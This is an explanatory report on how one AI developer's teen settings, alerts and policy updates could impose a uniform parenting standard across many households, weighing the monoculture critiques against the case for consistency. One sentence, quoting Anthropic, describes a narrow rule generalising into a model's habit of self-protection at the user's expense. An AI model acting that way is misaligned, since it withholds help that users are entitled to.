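# Normative monoculture when one AI model sets parenting standards for many households

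## How one company's settings reach millions of families

In farming, a monoculture is a field sown with a single variety, so one blight can destroy the whole crop. People who study algorithms use the word for a state in which many decisions of one kind depend on the same model or rule, as when hundreds of employers screen job applicants with the same software. In a normative monoculture, the decisions share a standard of right conduct rather than a factual prediction. This report concerns parenting standards, which are rules or thresholds that mark some parental conduct as acceptable, some as risky and some as neglectful. Examples include how old a child must be to stay home alone and how much privacy a fifteen-year-old is due.

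Countries, courts and grandparents have long answered questions about parenting differently. A chatbot developer can give every household that uses its product the same answer, and can change that answer overnight, because they all use the same model. Critics say this replaces the varied, correctable errors of the many people who judge parents now with one shared error that is harder to see. Defenders answer that varied human judgment is itself unfair, and that one standard is easier to check and fix.

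### The human system

Child protection in the United States, and in broadly similar form in many other countries, starts when someone such as a teacher, doctor, neighbour or relative tells a hotline that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. State laws require many professionals to make these reports. A screener at the agency compares the report with the legal definitions and either closes it or passes it to a caseworker. The caseworker visits the home, talks to the child, the parents and often the school, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and recommends what to do. Many cases end there, with no finding or with an offer of help. If the agency wants to supervise the family against its will or place the child elsewhere, it has to persuade a judge, although in an emergency the agency or the police can usually act first and go before the judge soon afterwards. Parents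 can contest the allegations in court and appeal the ruling.

Each step involves a protective judgment, a decision that a child needs protecting, which may lead to advice, a restriction, an alert or a report. A different person usually makes each judgment. Legal definitions of neglect are also open to interpretation, so screeners in two neighbouring counties can treat the same phone call differently.

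### Advice, defaults and alerts

A chatbot has no place in that sequence, but it can affect family life in three ways. The mildest is advice, which parents ask for and may ignore. How many parents ask, and how many act on the answers, is a separate empirical question.

A default setting applies unless someone changes it. On a teenager's account, it can determine which subjects the model will discuss or whether the model will finish a homework problem. Neither the parent nor the teenager has to agree to the setting first.

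A safety notification is a message from the developer to a parent about a serious risk detected in a teenager's use of the AI. In some cases, the developer contacts the police instead. Either way, someone at the company, or a system it built, has judged that a particular young person is in danger or dangerous.

A policy update is a change the developer makes to a model, its written rules or its product settings that alters how the model behaves for every user the update covers.

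In an invented case, a mother asks a chatbot whether her eight-year-old can walk to school alone, and it responds with questions about the traffic, the distance and how the child feels about it. That night the developer releases an update. The next morning the chatbot describes the same walk as neglect to every parent who asks, with small differences in wording, although no legislature has changed the law and no court has considered the question. If the new standard is used for advice, it worries this mother. If it sets the chatbot's default behavior, a fifteen-year-old who mentions a little brother walking alone might get a prompt to tell a trusted adult. If it triggers alerts, somebody outside the conversation would receive a message about the walk.

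### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

No developer is known to have made that update, but OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's rules for teenagers several times in a year. It documented the changes as it made them, so they are the best real example to study.

OpenAI came under pressure largely because of deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. According to The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its protections could become less reliable over long conversations. On 29 September 2025, it introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and change some of the teenager's settings.

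The written standard followed on 18 December 2025, when OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a set of Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave. The principles rest on four commitments: to put teen safety first even when it may conflict with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. The model is to take extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, graphic material, drugs and risky activities, eating problems and body image, and requests to keep secrets about something unsafe. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

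Few parents would object to the part about self-harm. Families are more likely to disagree about romance, body image and secrets, and OpenAI has taken a position on these for all of them. The company is generally wary of that role. When it explained the Model Spec in March 2026, it argued against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, since that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Ranking a teenager's safety above other goals is also a moral judgment, and although that judgment is widely shared, families disagree about what counts as unsafe.

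At that point the teen rules still depended mostly on users giving their real age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published on 20 January 2026, describes a separate model that removed much of that dependence. The model estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from the account's age, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI applies the teen restrictions if the estimate is under 18, or if it is unsure of the user's age or lacks information. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account may later move from the adult version to the teen version, even if its owner gave a date of birth at sign-up. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside verification firm.

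In July 2026 OpenAI widened the alerts, which until then had concerned self-harm. Its post *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) said the company would also notify parents with linked accounts when it deactivated a teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. The post also defended letting teenagers use the product, comparing a ban until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet.

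OpenAI combined these settings on 18 August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens, which rolled out globally, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI automatically applies this version to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The launch added "responsible homework reminders". When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut, these redirect them to Study Mode, which works through problems with guiding questions. The launch also tightened the rules on attachment, under which the model should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

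In October, OpenAI released its first figures on teenage use, which are self-reported but give some idea of its reach. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reported that nearly 1.2 million teenagers used a single feature, a tool for visualising mathematics and science, in one week, so the total on the service must be higher. Average use was under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent talked with the chatbot for more than three hours without a break.

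### What parents can set and what they cannot see

Enrolment in the teen version is automatic, but parental controls require both the parent and the teenager to opt in. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026) takes this distinction from OpenAI's policy chief, who said the product should be safe without those controls. A change to the teen defaults therefore reaches every account that the system treats as a minor's, while a change to the alerts reaches only families who have linked accounts. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* pointed out that teenagers have little incentive to link them.

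For a family that does link, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists these settings.

| Setting | What it governs | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra limits on graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Whether OpenAI can use the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |
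| Saved memories | Whether ChatGPT draws on stored details to personalise replies | On where available; may be off in some regions |
| Health | Access to the health feature, including connected health data | On where available |
| Voice and image generation | Access to each feature | On |
| Codex network access and cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can reach online services and public websites | On |
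| Study mode and study hours | Whether new chats start with guided questions, always or at set times | Off |
| Quiet hours | Times when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Off |
| Safety notifications | Messages to the parent about serious concerns | On |

If a parent links accounts and changes no settings, their teenager can use ChatGPT at any hour, with voice and images, and the company may use the teenager's conversations to improve later models. Many parents would choose differently on at least one of these points, and they can. The company keeps other choices for itself. Turning off the sensitive-content filter leaves the other teen protections on, and the list of controls does not include the homework reminders, so a family that is happy with quick homework answers has no listed way to turn those reminders off.

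Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations or watch activity as it happens. OpenAI's support staff will not supply a transcript, even after an alert. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent gets a message, the alerts stop and the parent's settings no longer apply.

A smaller rule on the same page shows how a product setting can unintentionally decide a family question. A parent can link with several teenagers, but a teenager can link with only one parent or guardian at a time. If the parents live apart, only one of them controls the settings and receives the alerts, a kind of authority that a judge might hold a hearing to assign in a custody dispute.

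### When somebody else hears about it

OpenAI may notify a linked parent in three cases: trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern, they identify behaviour that may point to disordered eating, or the company deactivates the teenager's account over conversations relating to violence. People review the first two kinds of case before any message is sent. For deactivations, OpenAI says only that the process may differ. The message briefly describes the type of concern and may include sources of help, but it contains nothing the teenager wrote.

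The thresholds involve a choice about which mistakes to prefer. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the post that launched parental controls, says the company might sometimes raise an alarm without real danger but would rather do that than stay silent. The criteria for violence are narrower, and the July 2026 addition to the post excludes fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions. Caseworkers and school counsellors each make the same trade-off somewhat differently, whereas OpenAI makes it for all the families it alerts.

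Conversations may also reach the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and the company bans the user if it finds a serious enough violation. It investigates a small number of cases further, and notifies law enforcement when the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because someone planning violence may never mention a target or a date. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI reviews the appeal itself, whereas a parent in the child-protection system can take the case to a judge who does not work for the agency.

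OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that had advised it on the original parental controls, disagree about how reliably the alerts arrive. Common Sense Media tested the teen version after its launch with more than 4,000 prompts. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reported that newly created accounts linked to parents produced no alerts, even when testers spent up to an hour on suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI replied that linking and activation can take hours and that many of the tests may have ended before the controls were active. According to InfoCom, Common Sense Media countered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

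The tests used a little over a dozen accounts and no real teenagers, so they cannot give a failure rate. But OpenAI agrees that no alerts can go out for a period after accounts are linked, and its help page now tells parents to expect this to last up to a few hours. Every newly linked family is exposed to this gap, which comes at a bad time if a worried parent is setting up the link that evening.

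### Changes since August

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) goes through the changelog and mentions no new rules for teenagers in this version; the clarifications about teenagers came in the 18 August edition. Two of the October changes are relevant to parenting standards. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that replies should suit the user's language, culture and circumstances, and it added a principle about following relevant social norms. A model that followed local norms might answer the question about the walk to school differently in Tokyo and in Dallas. It is hard to tell from the text how far the new wording will produce that result.

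In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority did not change. Developers and users cannot override root-level rules, which only the Model Spec itself can contain, but a user can set aside a user-level principle by saying so. In the invented update, if the new view of the walk to school were only a user-level default, the mother could tell the model to judge by the custom of her own town, but she would first have to notice that the model was applying a default.

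The October rewrite also shows that a rule can change on paper well before the model's answers do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the text. Training a new model can also shift its answers about eight-year-olds while the published rules stay the same, and someone who watched only the document would miss that change.

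Other developers set different age limits. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users to enter a birthday showing that they are adults, according to Semafor. It therefore has no teen defaults or parental alerts to change, though a parent can still ask Claude for advice about an eight-year-old. Some differences between companies may narrow. Meta has announced that it will notify parents when a child discusses self-harm with its chatbot, as OpenAI already did, and OpenAI has released its teen safety policies for other developers to build into their own products.

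### How far this is from child protection

None of these systems removes a child from a home or makes a legal finding about a parent. OpenAI's three grounds for notifying a parent all concern the teenager's state or conduct, not the parent's. Its published process for referring cases to the police covers people who may harm others. For the hypothetical update to put a family under investigation directly, a developer would have to add a trigger about parental conduct and send the result to a child-protection agency, and the agency would have to act on it. The strongest version of the worry, that one release changes which parents the state treats as neglectful, is a projection.

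The company's settings could also reach a family indirectly, without any new feature. A neighbour who sees the eight-year-old pass each morning can ask a chatbot whether that is neglect, read that it is, and call the hotline. The screener who takes the call still has to compare the report with the law.

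## The case against one standard

The screener who takes that call brings her own experience to it, and so do the caseworker and the judge who may see the family later. The critics' argument starts there. Many people judge parents, and they make different mistakes, so a family that meets the wrong person first has a reasonable chance of later meeting someone who doesn't share the mistake. These people need not be right more often than a model for the argument to work, so long as they go wrong about different families. (How far they really do is an empirical matter, since people with the same training may have the same blind spots.)

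A model, by contrast, repeats its mistake wherever the same circumstances come up, as in the invented update about the walk to school. At least one developer accepts much of this premise. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its chatbot, Claude, says that because many people with different needs send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. Anthropic also warns that nudging so many people towards Claude's own views could have an "outsized effect on society", and lists a "homogenization of views" among the results to avoid. It also accepts that a given version of Claude could hold mistaken views, which people would need to catch before those views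 spread.

Anthropic believes that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, which bears on the critics' worry. For example, it says a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic might generalise into a habit of self-protection at the user's expense. Similarly, a rule about walking to school could make a model stricter about playgrounds, babysitting and afternoons alone at home, although nobody at the company had decided anything about those.

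The critics' last premise is that no unaffected family remains. If every household gets the new standard at once, nobody can compare those families with similar ones who kept the old standard, and a mother who doubts the model's verdict gets the same one when she asks again. This isn't literally true today, since many families never use a chatbot and those who do can choose among several companies. But the critics' argument doesn't need it to be literally true. Families who avoid chatbots may differ too much from users for the comparison to be informative, and another company's model may have learned the same mistake.

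Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse how that happens when several providers' models learn from one set of data. They ask how likely it is that every model misclassifies the same person. If a small group makes up a fraction s of the population and the shared data hold m people drawn at random, the chance that the data include nobody from the group is (1 − s) to the power m. For a group of one in 1,000 and a dataset of 1,000 people, that is about 37 percent. If the data do include nobody from the group, all the models may misjudge the whole group, however accurate each is on average, and a member gains nothing by trying a second or third provider. The mathematics covers classifiers trained on labelled examples. Chatbots learn from far more text, so their training data probably include some trace of a community in which ten-year-olds routinely mind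 their younger siblings, though perhaps mainly in disapproving accounts by outsiders. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites some evidence that language models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

The critics conclude from these premises that one shared standard is more dangerous than many varied ones, even if it is no less accurate, though this inference is harder to justify than it looks.

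### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose N households each receive a protective judgment that has probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two households have correlation r. When r = 0, a mistake about one family doesn't make a mistake about another more likely, and when r = 1, the judgments are either all wrong or all right.

For each household, count 1 if the judgment is wrong and 0 if it is right. The share of households misjudged is the average of these counts, and its expected value is p whatever r may be. Its spread does depend on r. Each count has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of counts has covariance r·p(1 − p). There are N single counts and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so adding them up and dividing by N² gives

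variance of the share = p(1 − p) [ r + (1 − r)/N ].

With a million households and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives these figures:

| Correlation r | Expected number misjudged | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | about 218 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | about 21,800 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | about 68,900 |
| 1 | 50,000 | about 217,900 |

In the first row, the number of misjudged families will almost certainly be between 49,000 and 51,000. In the second row, 30,000 or 70,000 would not be unusual. In the last row, there is a 95 percent chance that the standard misjudges nobody and a 5 percent chance that it misjudges all one million households.

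As the number of households N grows, (1 − r)/N approaches zero but r stays the same. Adding households therefore cancels out independent errors but leaves shared ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, describes this remaining error as an aggregation floor and predicts that it will persist as the number of agents rises.

Even when one model judges every family, r is below 1, because a mistaken rule about walking to school, for example, affects only families whose children walk. If a developer knew that its model misjudged exactly 5 percent of cases, and families' circumstances were unrelated, the total would again be about 50,000, give or take 218, even with a single model judging everyone. The correlation comes from not knowing in advance how good a particular update will be. If the updates a company might plausibly release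 have error rates that average 5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, r is 0.01. So this seemingly negligible correlation reflects ordinary uncertainty about whether the next release will misjudge 3 percent of families or 7 percent.

Suppose 10,000 caseworkers each judged 100 of the families instead. In the most erratic case, each caseworker is either right about all 100 or wrong about all 100, with the same 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The standard deviation is then about 2,180 families, a tenth of the figure for r = 0.01. Even crude mistakes by individuals largely cancel out across a country if the individuals don't share them.

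Measuring r is harder than using it in a formula. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement between models depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions are compared. Two models that both fail on the hardest custody questions look strongly correlated if the baseline treats every question as equally difficult, but they may look independent if it accounts for difficulty. A critic who reports a high r therefore needs to state the baseline used.

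The value of r does not affect the middle column of the table. A mother choosing between the worlds in the table, without knowing which families would be unlucky, would face a 5 percent chance of misjudgment in each. Correlation makes the total number of errors less predictable without raising its average, so the critics need a further reason to think that bunched errors do more damage than scattered ones.

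### When bunching does damage

One possible reason is that harm grows faster than the number of families affected. If harm rose with the square of the share misjudged, expected harm would equal p² plus that share's variance. In the example, with the same average number of mistakes, expected harm is about 19 percent higher at r = 0.01 than at r = 0, and at r = 1 it is twenty times as high as at r = 0. Financial markets can behave somewhat like this, because each forced sale lowers the price for the next seller. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules moved together and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

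Bad advice about bedtimes doesn't spread from house to house in that way. The closest parallel in child protection is a hotline with a fixed number of staff. It can absorb some mistaken calls every week, but if a faulty standard prompted several years' worth at once, screeners would be late to reach children in real danger. The squared-harm argument is therefore fairly strong for alerts and reports, which draw on limited human attention, but weak for advice. Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of households affected. A parent called neglectful by one official may feel singled out, while a parent who gets the same absurd warning as everyone else can laugh about it with other parents.

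Shared errors may also take longer to discover. When similar families follow different rules, differences in how their children fare eventually show up. If a developer changes the rule for everyone at once, without keeping a holdout group on the old version, it can only compare outcomes before and after, and the weather, the school calendar and the news change in between. An error that hurts people in an obvious way may still be easy to spot, since thousands of identical complaints arrive in a week, so the critics' point applies mainly to errors whose harm is less obvious. A standard that is too permissive may lead to an accident that reporters cover, while one that is too cautious leads to more driving, less independence and some needless worry, spread thinly over many homes, which hardly anyone reports to the company.

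### How a better model can make joint decisions worse

Warnings about monoculture usually concern shocks, such as a blight that wipes out a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even when it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Nobody sees the candidates' true worth, so each firm relies on an imperfect ranking. It can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two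 conditions on how the rankings behave, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their human evaluators. They compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver sensibly takes it.

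An invented example shows how this could happen in child protection. A county agency and a charity each have time to visit one of three families, and in one of the three a child is in danger. Using its own judgment, each organisation ranks that family first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. A shared model does better, with 55, 27 and 18 percent. If both organisations use the model, they visit its top two families and reach the child 82 percent of the time. If each uses its own judgment, the first visitor reaches the child 50 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the second visitor chooses between the two remaining families and picks the right one 65 percent of the time. That is the 50 percent in which it ranks the right family first, plus half of the 30 percent in which it ranks it second, because half the time the family it ranked first has already been visited.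 Together they reach the child 82.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than when both use the more accurate model.

This happens because the model's second choice comes from the same flawed reading of the evidence as its first. When the first visit goes to the wrong house, a fresh opinion is therefore more useful than the next name on the model's list. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the same effect for a hiring committee with two posts to fill. Under the first of their two conditions, the committee does better to fill the second post by meeting again the next day and drawing up a new ranking than by hiring its original runner-up.

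The loss in the example is half a percentage point, and it depends on the assumption that each organisation cares about its own record of finds. If an agency and a charity cared only that someone reached the child, they could agree that one would use the model and the other would rely on its staff. That would raise the figure to about 84 percent, higher than if both used the model or both relied on staff.

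The theorem also assumes that the two parties choose from one pool, which shrinks with each choice. It therefore fits home visits, places in a parenting programme or foster placements, but not a million mothers asking about the walk to school, because the answer one mother gets takes nothing away from the others. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends the argument to courts, warning that institutions which all rely on one system could overlook extenuating circumstances or new legal trends that its standard model doesn't accommodate. Such correlated errors are plausible, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof doesn't establish them, because two judges sentencing different defendants aren't competing for them.

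### Arbitrary lines, drawn everywhere

One objection from moral philosophy does apply to the mother's case. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one decision-maker is not usually a moral wrong in itself. An employer who turns down applicants for no good reason is foolish, but the applicants can go elsewhere. Arbitrary treatment becomes wrong when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts a person out of many opportunities for the same poor reason.

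Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kyle Behm, a job applicant, was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to were using the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on his mental health condition. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman object to such exclusion even when the people shut out do not belong to any recognised social group. This differs from ordinary discrimination, which must be shown against a group. In later work, Creel has argued that the excluded could reasonably reject the arrangement if an alternative with few drawbacks would spare people this fate rather than just shift it to others. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its own decisions.

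Parenting standards are full of arbitrary lines. Nobody can show that a child becomes ready to walk to school at nine rather than at eight and a half. If a grandmother insists on nine, a neighbour may still say seven. But if an AI developer settles on nine, a parent could meet the same number in the chatbot's advice, in a default setting on an older sibling's account and in the opinion of a neighbour who asked the chatbot first. The parent may have no better argument against nine than before, and no longer hears from people who would have said seven.

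Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion objection for hiring because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. When a shared algorithm shuts one applicant out, someone else gets the job, so the same number of people end up without work. That reply doesn't carry over to parenting, because there is no limit on how many parents can be in good standing, and every family covered by one rule could fail it. Hedden and Raghavan grant that without a limit like the one on jobs, strict monoculture would probably exclude more people, and they give the example of film juries that could all honour the same actor. A parenting standard is also a fixed mark, and they accept that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed mark, an applicant would have a better chance with many algorithms than with one.

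The effect of a shared standard, however, depends on whether a family needs one favourable opinion or needs to avoid a single unfavourable one. Suppose five people see the boy on his walk, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly taking it for neglect. If they judge independently, all five will be wrong only about once in 3.2 million cases, so a mother looking for somebody to agree with her will almost certainly find one. But the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is about 23 percent, and one is enough to call the hotline. If all five ask the same chatbot and believe it, both chances are 5 percent. Varied opinions therefore help a parent who can ask several people for advice, but they increase the risk to a parent whom any one observer can report. Creel and Hellman's concern with lost opportunities fits the first situation much better than the second.

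### Learning which practice works

The discussion so far has assumed that each judge or model errs at a fixed rate. But people learn over the years which practices work better, and a shared source of advice may slow that learning. Hedden and Raghavan, who defend monoculture against most of its critics, call this perhaps the most compelling objection to it. They develop it using the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in computer science named after the slot machine.

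Their version has two options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. People arrive one after another, and each picks an option and sees whether it works, but not how the other would have turned out. Everyone acts greedily, meaning that they choose whichever option has the better record so far and never try the other just to gather information. Hedden and Raghavan think this is realistic for an assistant that searches on a user's behalf, because nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform later buyers. It is at least as realistic for parents, who will not try what looks like the worse way to settle a baby just to gather data.

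Monoculture here means that everyone sees the results of everyone who came before. In the polyculture, people are divided into groups and see only their own group's results. All the groups start from the same small record of trials. At the end, an imaginary observer pools all the results and picks the option with the better record. The society has failed to learn if the observer cannot identify the option that is actually better.

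Hedden and Raghavan first ran the test as a simulation with 1,000 people. They drew the two success rates at random from a distribution centred on one half, and varied the size of the starting record and the number of groups. Monoculture failed more often than polyculture at every size of starting record they tried, and the society failed less often when it had more separate groups. They then proved that, once enough people have taken part, a single group that shares everything is more likely to fail than several groups learning on their own, whenever the two success rates differ.

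Bad luck in early trials can make a shared standard settle on the worse method. Suppose that when a toddler won't stay in bed, staying in the room until the child is asleep helps 60 percent of families, and leaving and coming back at intervals helps 50 percent. In the first few trials, staying helps two families out of five and leaving helps three out of five. Every parent who consults the record now leaves the room. Their results hover around 50 percent, above the 40 percent recorded for staying. The figure for leaving will probably never drop as low as 40 percent, so nobody stays in the room again or discovers that two out of five was a fluke. More data doesn't help, because all of it is about the method parents already use.

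Suppose the parents are divided into five separate groups with the same unlucky start, and each group has a 60 percent chance of getting stuck on the worse method for good. The observer is misled only if all five get stuck, which has a probability of 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. If even one group settles on staying while another settles on leaving, results for both methods keep coming in and reveal the true rates. More generally, if a single group gets stuck on the wrong option with probability w from a given starting record, the chance that k separate groups all do so is w to the power k. With more than one group, this is smaller than w for any w between 0 and 1.

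None of this helps families stuck in the wrong group unless someone acts as the observer, because the theorem is only about whether the information exists somewhere in society. In parenting, the observers would be paediatricians, researchers or parents who move between communities. Separate groups that never compared results would go on making different mistakes indefinitely. The theorem therefore supports variety together with comparison.

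The theorem also assumes that anyone can choose either option, whatever others choose. Hedden and Raghavan say the theorem gives a strong reason to favour polyculture where this condition holds, but they point out that it does not hold in hiring, because two firms cannot employ the same person at once. Most parenting practices easily meet the condition. One family's bedtime routine doesn't stop others from choosing their own, so here too the critics have a better case about parents than about employers. For rationed things such as programme places, polyculture's advantage may be smaller but need not vanish. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate judgments still led to better choices over time than a shared judgment of the same quality.

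Other assumptions fit less well. The bandit model needs a result that everyone can see and agree on, which is nearly true of whether a toddler slept but not of whether a fifteen-year-old had the right amount of privacy. A chatbot also rarely gets feedback on how its advice turned out, so it may not accumulate a record as the greedy chooser does. Its developer's training choices could fix a practice in place for reasons unrelated to results. The neglected alternative would still get no new evidence, but the theorem wouldn't describe how it came to be neglected.

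Small departures from uniformity can also break the deadlock. Hedden and Raghavan note that big platforms already experiment by showing users some results that look second best. They add that differences in taste, or a modest number of people who ignore recommendations or enjoy taking risks, can provide enough exploration for everyone. Parents seem likely to do some of this on their own. Many will stay in the room because their own mothers did, or because the chatbot's method failed.

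Parents who depart from the standard are easier to find for a bedtime routine than for anything it labels as neglect, because ignoring sleep advice risks a bad night, while letting a son walk to school after the hypothetical update risks a call from a neighbour. If enough parents stop allowing the walk for that reason, there will be fewer children whose experience could show that the label was wrong.

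## The case for one standard

Defenders of a single standard say that officials should treat like cases alike, and that whether a child stays at home shouldn't depend on who was on duty when the call came in. Their argument starts from a family that has to live with the view of one caseworker, whom the agency picked because she had room for another case. Disagreement among the people who judge parents benefits a mother who can ask around for a second opinion, but this family can't do that.

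### Who happens to be on duty

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. An extract in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) describes American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Judges received the cases at random, so differences between the applicants can't easily explain such a wide gap. In another example from the extract, some child-protection managers are much more likely than others to place a child in foster care.

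In a summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein trace the variation to three sources. Some people are stricter than others across the board (level noise). The same person may judge the same case differently when tired or in a bad mood (occasion noise). People also differ in what they are strict about (pattern noise), so one caseworker worries most about a filthy kitchen and another about a child walking alone. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three.

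Pattern noise is also the variety that critics of monoculture want to keep. Sibony and Sunstein agree that it reflects individual values and tastes, which we usually celebrate, but they consider it a liability where we expect consistency. That seems right for a caseworker, who has power over the family, but much less so for a grandmother, whose advice the parents can ignore.

Defenders of a single standard see little benefit in the fact that independent mistakes make the national total of misjudged families more predictable. Noise adds up rather than cancelling out, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2022). If one official wrongly removes a child from home and another wrongly leaves a different child in danger, one mistake doesn't offset the other.

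For a judgment on a scale, such as the age at which a particular child can walk to school alone, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average judgment and the right answer. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments around their own average. Suppose the right answer is eight years, and officials' answers average eight with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 0 + 2.25 = 2.25. A model that always answers nine has a bias of 1 and no noise, so its error is 1, lower than the officials' even though it is never right. If it always answered ten, its error would be 4, higher than the officials'. A single standard is therefore an improvement if its bias is smaller than the noise it removes, but nobody can check this without some agreement on the right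 answer.

Critics may object that every family is different and officials need room to account for this. Kahneman responded to a similar objection about judges in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, a 2022 interview in Issues in Science and Technology. He would let a decisive fact override the usual rule, but he thought that people who weigh the finer details of a case tend to give too much importance to trivial ones. A caseworker should take into account that the road to school has no pavement, but her impression that the mother seemed defensive may make her judgment worse.

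Kahneman's case for algorithms begins with the claim that they are noise-free, because they always give the same answer to the same problem. This is true of a fixed scoring formula, but a chatbot usually generates its words with some randomness, and its answer can depend on how a parent describes the walk. Two mothers in the same position may therefore hear different things. A larger problem with applying the argument to today's chatbots is that treatment becomes more equal only if the model replaces or guides the officials whose judgments vary. A chatbot that only advises parents does not reduce the noise among the screeners, caseworkers and judges who decide cases.

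The remedies proposed in the noise literature don't require a single model. Sibony and Sunstein accept that algorithms may violate people's expectation of a fair hearing by a qualified human. They suggest using guidelines to narrow officials' discretion without removing it, or combining several independent judgments. Kahneman called independence the deep principle behind their advice. He wanted witnesses who hadn't talked to each other and committees whose members had different backgrounds. On this view, people should disagree while gathering and weighing the evidence, and families should then get a consistent decision.

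### Finding discrimination

Kahneman also argued that noise hides human bias. If a caseworker's judgments are harsher on poor families but also vary from week to week, it takes many cases to separate the bias from the noise, while a bias in a consistent algorithm is easy to see.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) made a similar point in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* by comparing two studies of racial injustice. One used pairs of nearly identical résumés, some under names such as Jamal and others under names such as Brendan. It found bias on average but couldn't show that any particular firm was at fault. The other found bias in one identifiable product, software that hospitals use to decide which patients need extra care. According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, the software greatly underestimated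 the needs of Black patients, even when they were sicker than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the bias could more than double the number of Black patients who qualified for more support.

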